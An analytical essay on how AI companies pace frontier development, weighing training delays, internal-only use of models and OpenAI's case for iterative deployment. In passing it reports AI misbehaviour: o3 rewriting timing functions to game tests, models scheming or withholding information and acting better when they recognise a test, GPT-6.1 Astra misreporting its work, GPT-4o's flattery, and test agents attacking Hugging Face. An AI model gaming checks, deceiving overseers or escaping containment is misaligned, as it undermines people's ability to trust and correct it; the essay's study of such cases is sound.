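In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed the direction of Anthropic's steps but thought them far too small. The group's median estimate is that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's smaller experiments and everyone else's work continue.

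The 14-day rule may do more. Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is still larger than the effect of the training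 delay, presumably because the waiting period applies again to each new model.

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities. By this estimate, even the rule he wants Congress to pass would add about four months. The numbers depend on a speculative model, but the mechanism is simple enough to believe. It also bears on companies' motives, because a company that keeps working during a delay gives up less than the delay's length suggests.

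Lifland's group would pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do this safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

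### Alarm, publicity or protection from rivals

Many people in the industry were frightened. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees, from every American frontier company, signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and left Anthropic shortly before its share sale. In November, Axios reported similar alarm from more than two dozen insiders.

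Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. The article adds that his view remains an outlier, even among people who worry about such disasters.

The most influential evidence came from METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5. The company removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the finding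 on trust.

Alarm explains why the companies acted in the autumn and not a year earlier, but not why they went on releasing models. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic can do more good at the front of AI development, but a company that believed this would have launched Fable 5.2 whether it was frightened or greedy.

Others read the September essay as publicity for the share sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists this reading but prefers to take Amodei at his word. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be genuine but does not think the company that is winning should decide how fast the race goes.

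The argument that the delays were for publicity is stronger for September than for November. Anthropic first disclosed the training delay in its prospectus, as one of the risks. If it had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would have advertised it before 19 November, but it presented the delay as an achievement only afterwards. Anthropic still had a reason to care about its share price then, and Tech Trenches is right that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. But Tech Trenches also accepts that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

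A third group thinks that Anthropic wants rules that would keep out cheaper rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes Sacks but concludes that Anthropic's leaders are not faking their concern. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argued in November that large companies, which can afford many lawyers, would end up writing the rules and shutting out competitors.

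Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. Chinese developers sell many of the cheapest models, and he wants to keep the American export controls that make it harder for them to get chips. Tests, evaluators and secure computing clusters cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost a company with $81 billion in new money. Companies far behind the frontier might escape the rules at first, but the rules would apply to them just as they caught up.

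Other proposals make little sense as a way of protecting an incumbent. Amodei opposes a federal law that would override most stricter state laws. He also says that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A single national standard with legal immunity would be worth far more to Anthropic than what he asked for. Legislators could still make his plan more favorable to incumbents, so the text of a bill would be better evidence than the essay. The critics also have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, and a slowdown could cut demand for its chips.

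Anthropic drew sharp criticism from people who share its fears about AI. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The statement said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

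Amodei set out Anthropic's position in his November essay, arguing that the company makes the whole industry safer by showing that careful methods are possible and profitable. He asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but admitted that staying ahead speeds up the field.

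thezvi likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates will name whatever Anthropic wants to hear. He also judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the short term and sometimes does not. The autumn fits that description. Anthropic accepted a training delay whose cost it could easily bear, and it did not hold back the model it was about to go public with.

### When keeping a model pays better than selling it

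All these estimates count a model held back from customers as earning nothing. That was a fair simplification in 2022, but by late 2026 a company could use such a model to build the next one, which changes what an unreleased model is worth.

In August and September 2025, about a year before the delays, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included a question about what companies would do with models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The table gives the number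 of interviews in which each reason came up.

| What companies would do | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | Rivals could use it to catch up | 12 |
| | Computing capacity is scarce, and research needs it | 10 |
| | Others could misuse or copy the model | 6 |
| Release it | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| | Governments would step in | 7 |
| | Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
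| | Customers know valuable uses that the developer does not | 4 |
| | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The sample was not random, and one researcher sorted the reasons without anyone checking the results. The researchers used Claude to classify each participant's position. The counts therefore show little beyond which arguments were common among people close to the subject.

Both leading arguments are about money. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company that could sell the same computing to customers for $200,000 would do better to use it for research. The figure is a guess, and it can hold only for the best uses, since later experiments are worth less than the first ones. But it allows a rough correction to the earlier estimate that Anthropic would lose about $100 million by waiting a week if all its customers stayed.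 At ten dollars of research for each dollar of computing, Anthropic could recover that by moving about $10 million of capacity from customers to research, which is less than 1% of its weekly computing commitments.

The calculation changes if customers leave. In the harshest version of the earlier example, a week's delay cost $6 billion, and Anthropic would have to move $600 million of computing, nearly half of a week's commitments, to make up for it. Much of that computing would go to lower-value research. So a company can afford to keep a model to itself if its customers are loyal, but has to sell it if they are about to leave. A startup founder among the participants stressed the second case, saying that companies need to raise huge sums every year and must show investors growing revenue. Anthropic's share sale eased its need for cash but gave it public shareholders, who will expect that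 growth.

The METR report suggests that the first case is no longer hypothetical. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than its public ones, and that the recent speed-up is hard to see in the public models. Releases have become a poor guide to both a company's capabilities and its restraint, since a company can look careful by withholding a model while it gains more from the model than a customer would pay.

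A model in internal use can still do harm, as the July incident showed, and Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1, Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe wherever they ran but had an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, which implies a lower bar for models that only its own staff and systems use.

Anthropic's pause in general releases would, on its own, still let the company use a new model at full speed for research, and might free up computing capacity to do it. The 14-day rule restricts that use, so Anthropic is giving up something a profit-seeking company would increasingly want to keep. Two weeks is short, however, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work. Amodei's proposed law would go further and let regulators block the internal use of a dangerous model.

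## Does public release produce safety knowledge?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own tests had found faults. For years, though, it had defended early release by arguing that developers learn things about safety from public use that they cannot learn from tests. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment. If it is right, a company that releases models quickly to make money may still make AI safer, and a company that waits may learn less than it expects.

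### OpenAI's argument

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI looked back on almost two years of selling access to GPT-3. It had expected political disinformation to be a main form of misuse and had designed its rules and monitoring to catch it. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, but their purposes were much more varied, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles. When it let a few customers produce longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger.

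Four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people's own experience of the technology had brought them into the debate about it. In 2025 OpenAI explained why it no longer favoured holding models back. It argued that a company expecting human-level AI to arrive in one leap can prepare only by treating weak models with great caution. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and expected to learn from each one how to make the next safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

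The argument rests on four claims:

- Real use exposes failures that tests miss.
- Gradual release gives society time to adapt.
- Public experience brings scrutiny, research and regulation.
- Waiting makes the eventual jump in ability larger.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out", but wrote that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company might sometimes have to solve serious problems with governments before going further. In September he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that companies would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. On 18 November he still defended iterative deployment. He said that the only known way to make AI safe was to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

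### What use reveals that tests miss

Some faults are too rare for testers to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* conversations is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

| Who uses the chatbot | Conversations | Chance of at least one dangerous answer | Dangerous answers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 testers, 50 conversations each | 5,000 | 5% | 0.05 |
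| 10,000 customers, 30 conversations each | 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 500 million people, one conversation each | 500 million | Almost 100% | 5,000 |

The testers would probably miss the fault, so OpenAI is right that wider use can teach a developer something. But a limited release to 10,000 customers would almost certainly produce an example, and general release would add thousands of dangerous answers but little knowledge. General release has a clearer advantage when a fault is rarer or hard to recognise. If the developer noticed only one dangerous answer in ten, it would have a 26% chance of discovering the fault through the 10,000 customers.

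Several well-known faults came to light before general release, or without it.

| Fault | How it came to light | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and racist role-play with GPT-3 | OpenAI's monitoring | Mostly approved customers |
| Hostile behaviour by the Bing chatbot | A user's complaint in November 2022 | Users of a test in India |
| o3's cheating on tests | METR's evaluation | Evaluators before release |
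| GPT-4o's flattery | Users' complaints | Everyone |
| An attack on Hugging Face | The attack itself, in July 2026 | OpenAI, during a test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports of its work | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI |

Only the flattery was discovered through general release, and some of OpenAI's expert testers had already felt something was off. These cases are not a random sample, and companies probably never publicise most of the faults they fix before a launch. A proper comparison would count every serious fault found before and after release, and only the developers could supply those figures.

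Even OpenAI's best evidence, from GPT-3, came largely from a limited release. OpenAI published its lessons in March 2022, shortly after it ended the waiting list for access.

The Hugging Face attack seems to have taught OpenAI more than any customer complaint. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes Altman calling it the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. The attack was also one reason for that summer's two-week training pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The public had never used the model responsible for the attack. A defender of iterative deployment could rightly reply that the agents had operated in the real world, but they did so because OpenAI failed to contain a test.

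Testers can also look for behaviour that ordinary users have little reason to provoke. During a three-week evaluation before o3's release, METR found the model trying to game about 1–2% of its test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. In one timed task, o3 rewrote the functions that measured time to make its program appear to run very fast. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, similarly says that simulated high-stakes situations are likely to catch behaviour that would appear less often in ordinary testing with real users.

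But models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, on how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Special training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. Real use avoids this problem, but a company will learn of the deception only if it monitors for it, since a deceived user may never find out.

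### Time to adapt and the size of the jump

People cannot easily prepare for an ability they have never seen. But they also need time to prepare before the next model arrives, and developers have left them little. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 in less than a month, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks apart. In their study of the Mythos release, Landolt and colleagues assumed that users need nine weeks just to install a software patch.

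Adaptation can also require giving some people a model before others. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. This supports staged release, but not general release as soon as a model is ready. Altman does not seem satisfied with how the world has adapted since ChatGPT. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes him saying in November 2026 that it would be "very bad" to treat the next four years like the last four.

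Whether waiting makes the jump larger depends on what the developer does while it waits. The jump at each release equals its best model's monthly improvement multiplied by the number of months since the last release. If the developer goes from releasing every two months to every six while its best model keeps improving by 1 point a month, the jump grows from 2 points to 6. If it also slows its research so that the model improves a third as fast, the jump stays at 2 points and people have three times as long to adjust.

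Frequent releases may also speed up research, because they bring in money and prompt rivals to respond. A developer that improves its models by 1.5 points a month and releases every two months makes jumps of 3 points, as does one that improves by 1 point a month and releases every three months. After a year, the first developer's models have improved by 18 points and the second's by 12.

OpenAI's claim is therefore a good objection to holding back finished models while building better ones, which Anthropic's pause in general releases permits. But the claim doesn't apply to slowing research and releases together, which Altman now seems to accept that companies sometimes must do.

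Lessons from one model also apply to the next only if the two behave similarly. In 2025 OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". In April 2026 Altman wrote that the behaviour of new models would become harder to predict. If he is right, developers will learn less from each release about the next model, while mistakes become more dangerous.

### Scrutiny from outside

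General release lets outsiders study a model without asking the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations, most of them partnerships with the developer. In June 2025, METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement", which was possible because the weights were public. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published the results. Independent access is probably the best argument for release, because a company can refuse evaluators who need its permission.

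The effect on law is harder to measure. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, Altman had testified to the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, but legislators added most of its duties for makers of general-purpose models after the launch. ChatGPT seems to have changed what lawmakers worried about, though it did not start their work.

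By 2026, governments were reacting to models that the public could not use. According to Fortune (2026), the US government changed its approach because of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Public release may have been necessary to get politicians' attention in 2022, but it is much less necessary now that they are watching what happens inside the companies.

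### Who pays for the lessons and who receives them

People in a medical trial know they are in an experiment, have agreed to the risks, and can leave. OpenAI labeled ChatGPT a research preview in 2022, but the 500 million people who used it each week in April 2025 had not agreed to test a new way of rewarding its answers in training. A model can also harm people who never use it. In 2022 OpenAI gave the example of automated copywriting, which may help the seller while making public information worse.

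Release also speeds up rivals, as OpenAI's forecasters had warned before GPT-4. In November 2026 TheWrap quoted Altman saying that "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not really know what the other was doing. If each company learns mainly from its own users and keeps the lessons private, every competitor has to repeat the same mistakes on its own users.

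Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined how much companies publish about models in use. They collected papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these subjects. The companies' research increasingly focused on testing and training models before release.

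The figure is lower than one would expect if companies released models mainly to learn about their dangers. But the universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that university researchers lack the data, because only the companies can see how people use their models. The method may also undercount what companies disclose, because it leaves out system cards and a search of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant papers.

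Companies publish some of what they learn. OpenAI explained in detail an update that made its model flatter users, and Anthropic has reported people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. However, Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic's tool for studying conversations covered app users but not business customers who use Claude through the API. In 2022 OpenAI advised all developers to disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. But in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with US officials before the general release of GPT-5.6, without saying what they were.

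Some failures can't be undone, so people learn from them too late to use the lesson. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but no developer can recall weights it has published, as OpenAI acknowledged with gpt-oss. Deaths and biological attacks can't be reversed either. OpenAI's policy accounts for irreversible harm. The company wrote in 2025 that if the risks became unacceptable, it might restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools the model had helped make.

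### Learning without general release

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessments protect against blind spots. That protection is also a large part of its case for release. Companies have three main substitutes for general release, and each misses something.

| Substitute | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Known dangers, and faults that a determined person can provoke | Very rare faults, and the effects of months of use |
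| Limited release | Faults in real work | People unlike the chosen customers, such as children or lonely users |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company trains, monitors and uses its models | How the public uses them |

Paid testers can be a varied group. OpenAI says the more than 100 people who tested GPT-4o came from 29 countries, and the last of their four phases used the full iPhone app. But they knew their job was to find faults, and a tester is unlikely to confide in a chatbot every night for six months. Some of the worst harm alleged against GPT-4o involved people who did.

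In a limited release, people use the model for real work and have many more conversations with it. But the developer chooses the users, and a business's best customers are seldom the people most likely to be harmed. A company could include volunteers from the general public, as OpenAI planned to do after the flattering update.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, including some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR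 researchers employee-level access*, the biosafety group SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, does need permission to publish its results.

In September, Altman had also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of those agreements.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limit |
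|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

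These terms fall well short of an employee's access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo does have one important protection, which is that OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises.

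Evaluators also need time and staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another pilot in which OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary.

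Even the arrangement at Anthropic would not replace public use. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data among the few things METR's staff cannot see, so they may learn how Anthropic trains Claude without learning how teenagers talk to it. A limited release that included ordinary volunteers who agreed to let evaluators study their conversations would fill much of that gap, but it would still miss the rarest faults and the people who would never volunteer.

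### A sincere argument that also pays

Iterative deployment was not devised by sales staff. Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, who helped write the 2022 post, both later left OpenAI and publicly criticised it. They had little reason to make excuses for its business, and they acknowledged in the post that making powerful models safe could mean giving up "immediate opportunities for profit".

The argument that public release produces safety knowledge usually supports the decision that would also earn a company the most, so outsiders can infer little about a company's motive from its use of the argument. The Decoder made the same criticism of Altman's 2026 principles, saying they doubled as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. A person who benefits from a belief may hold it honestly and still examine it less carefully. Outsiders can more easily judge whether OpenAI means the argument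 when the release that would teach it the most about safety is smaller or slower than the one that would earn it the most.

A company that released models mainly to learn would do several things differently:

- Before a release, it would write down what it wanted to find out, how it would measure this and how many users it needed.
- It would stop at that number until it had the answer, even if many more people would pay.
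- It would decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the model.
- It would publish what it found, including how often faults occurred.
- It would tell users that they were taking part and let outsiders study the results.

OpenAI came close to this with its trial of longer GPT-3 texts, which involved few customers, tested a specific question and led to a published answer. That answer happened to favour letting customers do more. Its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was also small, but measured only whether people liked and used the model.

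In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI put off selling shares to the public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports Altman saying that a share sale could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. The delay was a limited sacrifice, because OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It is evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, but a decision to wait is not evidence that the company releases models in order to learn.

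After the flattering update, OpenAI adopted a rule on deception and unreliability that may have helped to stop GPT-6.1. This rule is the best evidence that release taught OpenAI something, but OpenAI could have learned the same lesson by listening to its expert testers before the update came out.
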